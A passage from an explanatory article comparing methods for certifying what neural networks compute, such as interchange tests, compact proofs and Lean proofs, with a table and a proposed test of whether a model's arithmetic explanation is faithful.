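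A Lean proof can cover infinitely many numbers, but it guarantees nothing about the model's next theorem. Gross and colleagues' guarantees, by contrast, cover every input a network can receive but don't identify which answers are wrong. A formal proof is also a valid procedure, so as an argument it meets the standard of procedure however the model found it, even by guesswork.

### Which standard each method can certify

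| Method | What success establishes | Standard | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interchange tests | The network uses the algorithm's variables on the tested inputs | Evidence for procedure | 12 billion weights |
| Certificates for swaps | Certain parts carry a variable, with a stated risk of error | Part of procedure | 7.6 billion weights |
| Compact proofs | Minimum accuracy over a whole range of inputs | Result | One-layer networks |
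| Compiled programs | The network runs a known program | Procedure, by construction | Small programs |
| Fixed number codes | Numbers enter in a known form | None alone | Language models |
| Lean proofs | One theorem is true as stated | Result | Any model |

Researchers could adapt an interchange test to the standard of reasons by using the model's own explanation as the hypothesis, though none of these methods directly establishes that a model meets that standard. To test Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it carried a 1 in 36 + 59, for example, they could look for a part of the model's state that holds the carry and swap it between sums.

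Success on many new pairs with a linear map would be good evidence that the explanation was faithful. Failure would be harder to interpret, because a linear search might have missed the carry.
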